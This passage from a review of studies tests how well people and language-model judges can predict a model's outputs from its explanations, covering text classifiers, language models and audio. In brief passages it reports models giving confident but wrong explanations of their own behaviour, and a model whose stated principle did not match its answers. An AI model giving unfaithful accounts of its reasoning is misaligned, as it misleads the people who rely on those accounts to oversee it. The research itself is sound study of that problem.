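These studies measure how people respond to answers they have already seen, but someone deciding which questions to give a language model needs to know in advance where it is likely to fail. Palod and colleagues could have tested whether participants knew this by asking them to estimate the model's accuracy in maths, physics and chemistry.

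## Text: editing documents and predicting language models' answers

If a loan model has six features, researchers can ask people about each one. A model that classifies hotel reviews may respond to thousands of words, only a small share of which appear in any one review. Nobody could rank all of those words, and a question about a single word covers very little of the model.

A word's effect may also depend on its context. "Cheap" might push a review towards "positive" in "cheap and cheerful" but towards "negative" in "cheap furniture". A linear model that gives each word a fixed weight can't make this distinction, but most modern text models can. For those models, a marginal-effect question has to specify the whole sentence as well as the word.

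Readers can often predict a model's label by judging the document themselves, just as they can predict an image model's label by identifying the bird in a photograph.

Researchers have mainly used two tasks that avoid some of these problems. In one, people edit a document to change a classifier's output. In the other, they predict how a language model will answer a question related to one it has already answered and explained.

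### Editing fake hotel reviews

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, asked 173 online workers to predict whether a model would label hotel reviews genuine or fake, and then to edit each review so that the model became less confident in its label. People can tell fake reviews from genuine ones with only about 60% accuracy, while the study's two models reached 88% and 90%. Judging whether a review was genuine was therefore little help in predicting a model's label.

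One model was linear. The other was BERT, a neural network that interprets each word in light of the words around it. For each review, participants went through three steps:

1. They read the review and guessed the model's label.
2. They saw the actual label and the model's confidence in it. During training, most groups also saw the important words highlighted.
3. They had three minutes to edit the review while watching the model's confidence change. They stopped early if the label flipped.

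Participants saw 20 training reviews with highlights and ten test reviews without them. One test review followed every two training reviews, which made it easier to remember what the highlights had shown. Hase and Bansal's participants had found this difficult.

Edits were not allowed to change the guest's experience. For example, an edit could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but it could not add an unfriendly member of staff. The researchers rejected edits that broke this rule or changed too much of the review.

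The study had seven groups of about 25 participants. Two groups, one for each model, saw no explanations. For the linear model, another group saw its actual word weights. For BERT, one group saw highlights from LIME and another saw highlights from Integrated Gradients. The last two groups saw word weights from a linear "student" model trained to imitate BERT's labels on about 13,700 other reviews. The student matched BERT on 88% of those reviews. One of these two groups also saw a list of 40 cue words, the student's 20 strongest for each label.

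Bold marks results significantly better than those of the group without explanations for the same model.

| Model | Explanation during training | Labels predicted correctly | Labels flipped in training | Labels flipped in the test | Drop in confidence in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.9 points |
| Linear | Its own word weights | 54.5% | **36.7%** | 16.0% | 8.9 points |
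| BERT | None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | **23.6%** | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| BERT | Student's weights | 60.5% | **32.2%** | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| BERT | Student's weights and cue words | 55.7% | **40.6%** | **31.6%** | **23.6 points** |

No explanation significantly improved people's predictions. But people who had seen the cue words flipped 31.6% of BERT's labels in the test, compared with 12.4% for people without explanations.

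Arora and colleagues also conclude that the linear model's own weights, and the student's weights without the cue words, helped people lower the models' confidence in the test. The evidence for this is weaker, because the 95% confidence intervals for the extra drop both include zero. They run from −0.2 to 6.0 points for the linear model and from −0.7 to 10.7 points for BERT.

The list of cue words may have mattered more than the accuracy of the weights. The linear model's weights were exact, while the student's only approximated BERT, yet people who saw the linear model's weights flipped only 16.0% of its labels once the highlights were gone. Highlights change with each review, but the list stayed the same throughout training. People seem to have remembered it, because 18.2% of their insertions in the test contained a cue word, compared with 17.1% in training. Giving the linear model's group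 a list of cue words too would have tested this explanation.

LIME's poor result can't be due to people ignoring its highlights, because 67% of their first substitutions were in the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, a higher share than with any other method. But these edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by Integrated Gradients or the student.

### Why people can edit well and predict badly

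Arora and colleagues argue that people may learn a few of a model's associations without learning how it combines them, and that editing detects this partial knowledge better than prediction does.

A simple calculation supports the argument. Suppose a linear model adds up the effects of 100 words in a review, each equally likely to push the score one point towards "genuine" or "fake", and a participant knows the direction of four of them. Using those four words, the participant would predict the label correctly about 56% of the time, barely better than guessing, because the label depends mostly on the other 96 words. But replacing a known "fake" word with a neutral one moves the score towards "genuine" whatever the other words are.

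Insertions make the difference larger because someone who knows that "bathroom" counts towards "genuine" can add the word to almost any review, but that knowledge improves their predictions only for reviews that already contain it.

The study's scoring may also have hidden some learning, because the accuracy figures cover all 30 reviews, including the first, which participants judged before they had seen any explanation. Scoring only the later reviews would have been a better test of what participants had learned.

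Participants could improve their editing score by trial and error, because they could still watch the model's confidence change during the test and keep whichever edits worked. They made 7.5 edits per review on average, and the groups without explanations flipped 12% to 15% of the test labels. Comparison with these groups removes much of the effect of trial and error, but a good score may still come from remembering a list of words and fitting them into sentences. Knowing such a list is useful for controlling the model but gives little insight into how BERT uses context.

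Allowing only one edit, without feedback, would make the test harder to pass by trial and error. Researchers could also give participants two prepared edits and ask which one will lower the model's confidence more. This keeps differences in writing skill from affecting the scores. The prepared edits can also include cases where the surrounding words give a cue word an unusual effect.

### Predicting the next answer from a written explanation

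A language model's written explanation often gives away the answer it explains. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) therefore asked people to use the explanation to infer the model's answers to related questions. They use the term "counterfactual simulatability" for how well an explanation lets people do this.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader goes through four related questions and works out which answer the explanation implies. (The example is based on one by Chen and colleagues, with made-up answers.)

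| Related question | Answer the explanation implies | Model's actual answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Can penguins fly? | Yes | No | Mismatch |
| Can ostriches fly? | Yes | No | Mismatch |
| Can bats fly? | None | Yes | Left out |

The reader should answer "yes" for penguins, despite knowing that they can't fly, because the task is to predict the model's answer. Readers may use common sense to fill gaps, such as knowing that a sparrow is a bird, but they should follow the explanation where it conflicts with their own knowledge. The question about bats doesn't count because the explanation covers only birds.

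Two scores summarise the result:

precision = matches ÷ questions the explanation settles

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

Precision here is 1/3. Generality depends on how similar the questions are. One measure of similarity is the number of words two questions share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined, ignoring common words such as "can". "Sparrows fly" and "penguins fly" share one word out of three, as do the other pairs, so generality is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

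A real explanation failed in a similar way. GPT-4 answered that a BLT sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. It then answered "no" when asked whether pork belly was hard to find there.

Leaving out unsettled questions is reasonable, because an explanation that covers only birds can't be judged by a wrong guess about bats. But, like letting people skip items, it allows a high score based on few questions. An explanation that settles only one question in ten has a precision of 100% if the prediction for that question is correct. Generality doesn't correct for this, because it measures how varied the settled questions are, not how many there are. Researchers should therefore also report the share of questions settled, which in this study was only 53% to 59% for general-knowledge questions that language models had written for the purpose.

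Explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84% on yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. Chen and colleagues consider this low, since guessing would score about 50%. When they forced a model to justify the answer it hadn't chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect very misleading explanations. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with how plausible people found the explanations, although different people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.39.

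Precision doesn't show how much the explanation contributed. The models had answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so a knowledgeable reader who gave the true answers to the related questions might have scored nearly as well. To measure this, researchers also need predictions made without the explanation.

### People and model judges on the same questions

Hong and Roth's experiment included such a baseline. Explanations raised their 28 volunteers' accuracy by only two percentage points, but appeared to help the two language models used as judges far more. The table shows the gains from GPT-4's explanations, in percentage points, for the volunteers and for GPT-4.1, the stronger judge. GPT-4.1's figures are averages of the results for explanations written before the answer and those written after it.

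| How the related question differed | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Added facts, such as "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger" | +6 | +1 |
| Replaced a key term, such as "car" with "sports car" | +4 | +20 |
| Overturned an assumption | +4 | +22 |
| Changed a word such as "all" to "some" | +2 | +22 |
| A language model wrote a new question | 0 | +19 |

Much of this difference comes from the scoring. People had to answer every question, but the judge could decline, and the researchers counted declined questions as wrong. On new questions written by GPT-4, for example, step-by-step explanations raised the judge's overall accuracy from 66% to 81%, mostly because it answered more questions (92%, up from 77%). Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 86% to 88%. If the judge had guessed at random instead of declining, its expected overall accuracy would have risen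 by about 7 points instead of 15.

The judges were also poor at reproducing individual people's predictions. Random guessing would match a person's answer 50% of the time. The weaker judge, GPT-3.5, matched about 60% of the time, and GPT-4.1 averaged 57% across question types.

Chen and colleagues had found much better agreement between GPT-4 and people. On the general-knowledge questions, Cohen's kappa was 0.49, compared with 0.50 between two people. But Chen's readers judged what an explanation implied, while Hong and Roth asked readers to predict the model's answer, whether or not the explanation determined that answer. A language model may be a good substitute for people in judging what an explanation implies but a poor one in predicting the model's answer.

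In one of the study's items, GPT-4 had answered that you couldn't replace bowling pins with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. Its explanation mentioned the size and weight of real pins, but also that the statues weren't made for bowling and would get damaged. Participants then had to predict its answer if the Oscars were modified to match the pins' size, shape and weight. The explanation supports either answer, so the rule for unsettled questions would probably exclude this item, but participants in this study had to choose one.

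Participants' written reasons suggest that explanations helped when they contained a criterion that applied directly to the new question. At other times, a convincing detail led people away from a correct first guess. One participant reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

### Highlighted evidence and written reasons

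Feature attributions are hard to compare with written reasons because they are scores rather than text. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* converts the attributions into sentences, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the relevant text. Three small language models answered questions about short passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

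| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions, across the three models |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 points |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 points |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 points |
| A reason written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 points |
| The most influential evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 points |
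| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 points |

Single words didn't help here, which fits the idea that a word's effect is hard to interpret without its context. Rewording the evidence more fluently didn't help either, and it did much worse than a whole sentence in a stiff template.

The large gain from step-by-step reasoning calls for more caution, because the reasoning can give away the model's answer. In one published example, the new question was when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. The model answered that the question had no answer, and the reasoning all but revealed this by including the remark that the passage doesn't mention the office. If many explanations contained such remarks, part of the gain came from leaked answers.

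Much of the reasoning's benefit also extended to predicting other models. Reasoning by Llama, one of the three models, improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so the judge seems to have learned mostly about the passage.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found the same pattern with 18 newer models. They converted records, such as patients' details, into short descriptions and asked each model for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a real record that differed in at most two features. Because a reader who already predicts well has little room to improve, they measured the gain as a share of that room:

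normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 80% to 86% is a normalised gain of 30%. The explanations produced normalised gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points before normalisation. But explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer worked nearly as well. The GPT-5 models showed the largest difference of any model family, with a normalised gain of 35.9% from their own explanations and 31.7% from another model's.

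Explanations from another model would also be a useful control in studies with people. If they help people predict the model's answers as much as its own explanations do, people may have learned how a sensible reader would approach the question rather than anything specific to the model.

In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation also misled all five predictors into giving the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

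Language models can give different answers to the same question, which limits how well anyone can predict them. Mayne and colleagues estimate that even a predictor who knew one model's most likely answer to every question could achieve a normalised gain of only 78%, compared with the 36% that the model's explanations produced. Sampling several answers to each question would help researchers avoid blaming an explanation for errors caused by the model's inconsistency.

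### When the reader is already a good predictor

A simulator's score depends on what it can work out without the explanation. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that the same explanations can raise one simulator's score and lower another's.

The researchers investigated unexpected behaviour in language models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers a piece of code would produce. After they renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only one of 30 responses contained the mistake. Simulators read the original conversation and predicted whether edits like this one would change the behaviour.

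Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to explain their own behaviour, using reports from thousands of such investigations. Before training, the models' explanations didn't improve the predictions of any of five simulators. After training, the explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. The new explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and the researchers suggest that the strong simulators were capable enough to be misled by them. They add that strong simulators already predict well from the conversation alone, so explanations can help them only a little.

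People could resemble either kind of simulator. An experienced programmer might guess that the names "max" and "min" had misled Gemma, while someone who can't read code would have to rely on the explanation. Measuring people's accuracy without explanations would show how much they already know, but not whether they would notice a bad explanation.

Strong simulators also make null results harder to interpret. In the same study, three tools for reading a model's internal activity didn't help Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effects of edits. A person who can infer less from the conversation than Claude might still benefit from the tools, or might be misled by them.

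A simulator may also ignore the explanation and answer from its own knowledge of the subject, as Poché and colleagues found with text classifiers. The simulator's instructions in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warn that always predicting the correct answer will not work. A simulator can still ignore this warning, so researchers should check how often it predicts the correct answer when the model's answer is wrong.

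Of these studies of language models' explanations, only those by Chen and colleagues and by Hong and Roth compared simulators with people, and both measured how often the two gave the same answer. That rate doesn't show whether simulators and people benefit from the same explanations, which a researcher choosing between explanations needs to know. A simulator and a person can agree on most questions but benefit from different explanations, or disagree often and still rank the explanations in the same order.

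To find out, researchers could give people and simulators the same questions with several kinds of explanation, require an answer every time, and compare the gains. The people would need to include both experts and novices in the subject. The existing human data are too limited to answer this, because Hong and Roth had only about 100 questions of each type and the gains were a few points. Until someone runs such a comparison, simulators are most useful for preparing a human study, for example by finding explanations that leak the answer or questions whose answers are easy to predict without an explanation.

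## Audio: testing understanding of what is heard

Audio tests are slow because listeners have to play each recording through, whereas someone reading a written explanation can skip ahead or glance back. Playing 16 examples and 32 test clips of ten seconds each takes eight minutes, not counting replays or time spent looking at explanations. To compare two recordings, listeners also have to remember one while hearing the other.

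*Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) notes that many explanations of audio models are still visual or numerical. A common choice is a heat map over a spectrogram. A spectrogram is a picture of sound, with time running from left to right, pitch from bottom to top, and brighter colours for louder sounds.

Even specialists find these pictures hard to read. In *Vision Language Models Are Few-Shot Audio Spectrogram Classifiers* (2024), three experts from audio and speech laboratories sorted 80 spectrograms into ten kinds of sound, and their combined answers were 72.5% correct. They had trouble telling dogs from sneezes, which few people would confuse by ear. In *Seeing isn't Hearing* (2025), a trained phonetician answered correctly for 75 of 100 pictures of speech. The pictures therefore contain a good deal of information, but most participants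 in a user study would be unable to extract it.

Pictures are more promising when users already know how to read them. *Diagrammatization and Abduction to Improve AI Interpretability With Domain-Aligned Explanations* (2023) explains a model of heart sounds with murmur diagrams, which are conventional in medicine. Tall bars mark the two normal sounds of a heartbeat, and straight lines show whether a murmur between them gets louder, gets quieter or stays level.

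Explanations can also be audible. *AudioMNIST* (2018), which explains models that classify spoken digits, turned heat maps into sound and reports that people found the sounds easier to interpret than the visual heat maps. But audible explanations, like written reasons, can reveal the model's output, for example by playing the part of a recording in which someone says "seven".

### Predicting the emotion a model hears

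*Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process* (Zhang and Lim, 2021) tested explanations of a model that recognises emotion in voices. It is the only audio paper listed under objective understanding in the survey by Rong and colleagues. The recordings came from 24 actors who spoke fixed sentences, such as "Kids are talking by the door", in eight emotional tones, including neutral and calm. The words did not indicate the emotion, so people had to judge it from the voice.

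The researchers used three kinds of explanation:

- Saliency: a coloured bar under the transcript, darker at moments that mattered more for one emotion than for another.
- Counterfactual: the same actor saying the same sentence with a different emotion.
- Cues: a list stating whether the voice was lower, similar or higher than the counterfactual in shrillness, loudness, average pitch, pitch range, speaking rate and pauses.

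The counterfactuals were meant to be altered versions of the original recording. But a classifier recognised the intended emotion in only 30.7% of the generated clips, so participants heard real recordings instead.

People first had to pass a screening test in which they identified the words in a clip, found the most important word on a saliency bar, and compared the cues in two clearly different voices. The researchers recruited 175 people and excluded 14 who never played a clip, which left about 32 in each of five groups.

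Participants practised on eight clips. For each, they named the emotion unaided, tried again with their group's explanation, and then saw the correct answer. In the main test, they labelled 16 more clips. They had explanations but not the model's predictions, because people in a pilot had tended to copy the predictions. For each clip, they spread 100 points across the possible emotions, and their score was the number of points they put on the correct one.

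The table compares each group with the one that had no explanation. The researchers made several comparisons, so they counted a result as significant only if p was below 0.005.

| Explanation | Points on the correct emotion | Rated helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | No significant difference | Slightly higher (p = 0.044) |
| Counterfactual | Higher, but not significantly (p = 0.016) | Higher |
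| Counterfactual and cues | Significantly higher (p = 0.0007) | Higher |
| All three | No significant difference | Higher |

The survey reports this as a gain for counterfactuals combined with cues, but no gain for counterfactuals or concepts alone. That is too negative about counterfactuals, which narrowly missed a strict threshold. No group in the controlled experiment saw cues alone.

Zhang and Lim conclude that adding saliency cancelled the benefit of the other two explanations, perhaps by overloading people. The published results don't establish this, because they compare each group only with the group that had no explanation. The group with all three explanations may not differ significantly from the group with two.

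Saliency probably did poorly because its bar showed people when to listen but not what to listen for. The heat maps on curves in the experiment by Baer and colleagues had the same problem, since people still had to learn what a peak meant. In an earlier think-aloud study with 14 people, one took the bar to show changes in tone. Unreadable spectrograms can't explain saliency's poor result, because the bar used none and everyone had passed a question about reading the bar.

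### Recognising the emotion without knowing the model

Zhang and Lim say their test measures whether people can simulate the model, but they used only clips that the model had classified correctly, so the right answer was always the emotion the actor had intended. Participants named that emotion 49.9% of the time before seeing explanations, compared with 12.5% for guessing among eight emotions. The analysis accounted for differences in this skill, which makes the comparison between groups fairer, but participants could still answer correctly by recognizing the emotion without understanding the model.

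The counterfactuals make this problem worse. They were real recordings of the actor, so they would have sounded the same however the model worked. One participant described listening to the emotions that seemed possible and choosing the closest match, which is a sensible way to recognise an emotion but requires no knowledge of the model. The cue lists came partly from the model, but they also described differences between two voices that a listener could use directly.

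The experiment is therefore good evidence that reference recordings with named cues help people recognise emotions, but weak evidence that they help people understand a classifier. The model got about a fifth of its test clips wrong, and including some of those clips would have helped to separate the two effects.

### Checking what people can hear

A person who reads that one voice has a wider pitch range than another may be unable to hear the difference. In the practice trials, participants judged speaking rate and shrillness most accurately, and pauses and pitch range least accurately. One think-aloud participant disagreed with an explanation from the system that a happy voice and a surprised voice had similar speaking rates.

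People's inability to hear a cue can distort a comparison between explanations. Suppose a model has two possible outputs, and each of two explanations teaches a cue that lets people who can hear it predict 80% of the outputs correctly. People who can't hear the cue have to guess, and get 50% right.

| Cue | People who can hear it | Average score | Score among people who can hear it |
|---|---|---|---|
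| Speaking rate | 90% | 77% | 80% |
| Pauses | 40% | 62% | 80% |

The explanation about speaking rate looks 15 points better, although both cues are equally informative about the model. A researcher who saw only the averages might conclude that people had not understood the explanation about pauses.

*See What I Mean?* (2025) offers a useful way to divide up the problem. It separates perceiving an explanation, comprehending it and interpreting it, and applies the distinction to visual heat maps. For sound, a researcher could check four things before the proxy task:

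1. Can participants hear the recordings properly? In *Scene-Aware Audio Rendering via Deep Acoustic Analysis* (2019), online workers had to count tones in recordings that included very low and very high ones, and 261 of 269 passed.
2. Can they hear the cue? They listen to two clips and say whether the voices sound the same or different.
3. Can they name it? They say which voice has the wider pitch range, for example.
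4. Can they read the explanation? They say what it states about a clip.

Studies should test whether participants notice the cue even after checking their equipment, since someone with good headphones may still not notice pauses. The differences in this test should be about as large as those in the main test. Zhang and Lim screened people with easy differences, then asked about cues again during practice. But participants answered the practice questions after viewing their group's explanation, so those with cue lists could have read some answers off the screen.

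Eight pairs per cue would be enough for a rough check, since someone who guesses will rarely get seven or more right. With six cues and three-second clips, this adds about five minutes of listening.

Researchers should run the check before assigning people to groups. If they run it afterwards and drop those who fail, the groups may no longer be comparable, because one explanation may have trained its group to hear a cue. It is also better to report scores both for everyone and for those who passed. If most customers can't hear pauses, an explanation based on pauses is of little use to them, however well it works for the rest.

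Asking people about their hearing is a poor substitute for testing what they can hear. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) tested 80 people on fake videos, including hearing, hard-of-hearing and deaf participants and cochlear implant users. When only the sound was fake, success depended on access to sound, but hard-of-hearing participants did about as well as hearing ones.

People may also hear a difference without recognising what it means. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 people were asked to mark any parts of a recording that they suspected were synthetic. They did worse than chance at detecting fully synthetic speech, but their ratings of qualities such as how mechanical a voice sounded varied with the type of recording. Asking listeners only "Is this voice fake?" would not have shown that they could hear a difference.

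### Later studies mostly collect ratings

Several later studies of explanations for sound asked people to rate the explanations, which doesn't test what they know about the model.

In *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (2024), 15 people listened to the parts of a recording highlighted by an explanation. They knew the model's label and rated from 0 to 100 how well these parts matched it, taking sound quality into account. An explanation that isolated a dog's bark cleanly would score well even if the classifier had relied on background hiss.

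*XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) asked 20 people to rate written explanations of why a voice was fake. Participants knew every clip was fake and rated only how well the text fitted the audio. They preferred texts that drew on an explanation of the detector, but a text can describe a voice accurately and still be wrong about what the detector used.

For music, *Sequence-Based Explainable Hybrid Song Recommendation* played people a ten-second segment of a song as the explanation for recommending it. Eighteen of 27 agreed that this helped them understand how the system worked. Their agreement shows only subjective understanding, though the paper treats it as proof that the segment helped. A simple test of actual understanding would be to play three segments from new songs and ask which one the system would recommend to the same listener.

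### Synthetic voices as a test case

Detectors of synthetic speech may suit forward simulation better than emotion models do, because people are less able to answer from their own judgement. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who were given no explanations. They correctly identified 71.2% of fake clips and 64.1% of real ones, while a detector was right more than 94.5% of the time in every condition.

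Based on these figures, people who judged only whether each clip sounded real would match such a detector's answers about two-thirds of the time on a test with equal numbers of real and fake clips. A group that scored 65% with explanations would therefore have shown no knowledge of the detector, even though it beat random guessing.

Müller also compared the results with a 2021 baseline, when people identified 72.9% of fakes and 72.7% of real clips. The percentage of fakes called fake minus the percentage of real clips called fake has since fallen from 45.6 to 35.3 points, so people now distinguish fake from real speech less well, perhaps because the fakes have improved. Müller concludes instead that people haven't become worse at hearing signs of synthesis but have become more suspicious of real speech. Suspicion can't fully explain the results, because it should also have led people to catch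 more fakes.

Balancing the detector's correct and incorrect outputs would help less if people make the same mistakes as the detector. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large study in which people and detectors tended to fail on similar kinds of fake. The survey also reports that short training on cues helps listeners modestly, so an explanation that names cues may help them spot fakes without teaching them about the detector. Giving a comparison group general training on the same cues, but no information about this detector, would help separate these effects.

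### Other tasks that could work with sound

None of these studies used the tasks below to test what people know about an audio model, so the table lists proposals rather than established methods.

| Task | Possible version for sound | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-importance question | Rank loudness, pitch and speaking rate by their effect on the model | The cues often change together in real speech |
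| Marginal-effect question | "If this voice were slower, would its score for 'sad' rise?" | Editing may leave traces that affect the model |
| Manipulation task | Adjust pitch and tempo until the label changes | People can succeed by trial and error |
| Relative simulation | Choose which of three clips the model will score highest for "angry" | People have to remember all three |
| Failure prediction | Say whether the model will be wrong about a clip with traffic noise | People may not know the correct label |
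| Class-wise accuracy estimate | Estimate the model's accuracy for each emotion, or separately for groups of speakers and noise levels | Each group needs enough recordings to establish the true rate |

The tasks of ranking named cues and judging their effects seem the easiest to adapt to audio, because a researcher can alter one cue and run the new recording through the model. But playing a voice 20% faster also raises its pitch by about three semitones, so the researcher would need software that changes only the tempo. To check whether the model responds to the editing itself, they could raise the pitch, lower it back to where it started and see whether the output changes.

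For a manipulation task, participants could adjust pitch and tempo with sliders and listen to the result, but see the model's output only after submitting one version.

Participants could mark on a timeline which moment mattered, much as Erscoi and Kinnunen asked people to mark suspected synthetic speech. This question has no direct equivalent in a table of features. If the correct stretch runs from second 3 to second 5 and someone marks seconds 2 to 4, the two stretches overlap for one of the three seconds they cover together, which gives a score of 33%.

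*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) uses human annotations of when a sound occurs as a stand-in for the correct explanation. These annotations mark when a dog barks, for example, but not which parts of the recording the model used. The paper also shows that explanations can reveal models relying on misleading associations, and for such a model the annotations would be the wrong reference. Replacing one short stretch of audio at a time with neutral background sound, and recording how the output changes, would give a reference based on the model itself.

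## Where the tasks disagree, and why

Several studies suggest that an explanation can help people with one proxy task but not another, which would mean that the tasks don't all measure the same understanding. Each row below compares two results from the same study.

| Study | Explanation | Stronger result | Weaker result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | Prototypes | Counterfactual simulation: 9.5 points better | Forward simulation: 2.6 points worse, not significant |
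| Arora and colleagues | Word weights and cue words | Editing: 31.6% of labels flipped, against 12.4% without explanations | Predicting labels: 55.7% right, against 57.1% |
| Baer and colleagues | Fully correct heat maps | Predicting: 23 of 51 people did well | Stating the rule: 11 of those 23 didn't name it |
| Im and colleagues | Artificial "oracle" maps | Describing the models: 5 of 12 people noticed that one reacted to cars, against 1 of 6 without maps | Selecting the better model: 75.6% right, against 67.8%, not significant |
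| Alqaraawi and colleagues | Saliency maps | Saying what the network uses: 83.9% of the features named were things a map can highlight, against 54.6% | Predicting the output: 60.7% right, against 55.1% |

### When two results really differ

In Hase and Bansal's study, prototypes had a significant effect only on counterfactual simulation. But one significant result and one non-significant result don't show that the tasks disagree. For that, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects:

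difference = 9.53 − (−2.64) = 12.2 points

margin of error = √(8.55² + 9.59²) = 12.8 points

The interval runs from about −1 to 25 points, so the prototypes may have had the same effect on both tasks. (The calculation treats the two estimates as independent.)

The studies by Im and Alqaraawi are even weaker evidence. In each, people shown saliency maps did somewhat better on both tasks, so one task may simply have been more sensitive to the same benefit.

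Arora and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss, because the group with cue words flipped many more labels while predicting slightly worse. But points on the two tasks aren't equivalent. Dividing each gain by the standard deviation of people's scores on that task would put the two on a common scale. Baer and colleagues' result avoids this problem because the same people did well on one task and badly on the other.

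### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared forward simulation with a decision people might really make with an AI's help. Both online experiments used 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time.

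Each participant saw two kinds of explanation from the AI, each for 12 photographs. The example-based explanation showed four other plates of food that the AI classed as similar. The rule-based explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, so that people could reason from what they knew about those foods.

In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content of each plate and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no AI. The table compares the two kinds of explanation. The first row for the prediction task is calculated from the published averages.

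| | Predicting: examples | Predicting: ingredients | Deciding: examples | Deciding: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 72% | 72% | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |

Explanations helped people make the right decision. They did so 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations and 74% with explanations as well. Neither task showed an overall difference in accuracy between the two kinds of explanation. But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, people made the right decision significantly more often with examples than with the other kind of explanation, a difference that the prediction task's results didn't indicate.

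Buçinca and colleagues did not test whether the advantage of examples differed between the experiments. On the plates the AI got wrong, the gap is 16 points, plus or minus about 13 by a rough calculation from the published statistics, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They also got the same pattern of significant results when they repeated both experiments.

The preferences reversed more clearly. Most people who predicted the AI's answers preferred the AI that showed examples, while most people who made their own decisions preferred the one that showed ingredients. This second group also trusted the AI that showed ingredients more, even though they caught fewer of its mistakes.

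Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from attention. People can't predict an AI without studying its explanation, but they can make a decision by accepting its recommendation. Participants in the prediction experiment found the ingredient lists more demanding, so people making decisions may have skipped checking them. A study in which 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud gave this idea some support. Eight preferred examples, as in the prediction experiment, but the participants were mostly graduate students and too few to settle the matter.

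The two tasks may also disagree because they are scored differently. When the AI is wrong, people must give its wrong answer to be correct on the prediction task, but the true answer to be correct on the decision task. Suppose the AI mistakes apples and beets for avocados and bacon. A list that makes this mistake look reasonable would help people predict the AI's answer, but would also tempt them to accept it. We shouldn't expect the two scores to move together on such items, even if people pay equal attention to both tasks.

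The prediction task also had weaknesses. Because participants knew the fat content, they could have scored 75% by giving the true answer every time, but they scored 64%. They expected a wrong answer for about 40% of the plates the AI got wrong and 28% of those it got right, so they did foresee some of its mistakes. Every group saw explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped with this.

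In peer review, too, people liked explanations that didn't help them. Conference organisers have to match each paper to a suitable reviewer, and a model can score how well each candidate fits. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023) tested whether highlights help people choose. SHAP marked the words that raised or lowered the model's score. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) reports that people who saw highlights from popular explanation methods made significantly worse choices, even though they became more confident and most of them believed the highlights were helpful.

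In one item, SHAP did not clearly highlight a passage about rising river levels, the one detail that distinguished the right document from the others. Highlights that marked similar passages in the two documents worked better than SHAP or the model's scores alone, although they don't describe the model. SHAP might still have done better on a test of what the model responds to, but the study didn't include one. The study also used a simplified task and stand-in users, so it doesn't show how real conference organisers would choose.

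### Ranking saliency maps in three ways

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of saliency map using people's ratings, objective tasks and computed metrics. Grad-CAM colours broad regions of a photograph, LIME picks out whole sections, and Guided Backpropagation mostly traces the edges of important features.

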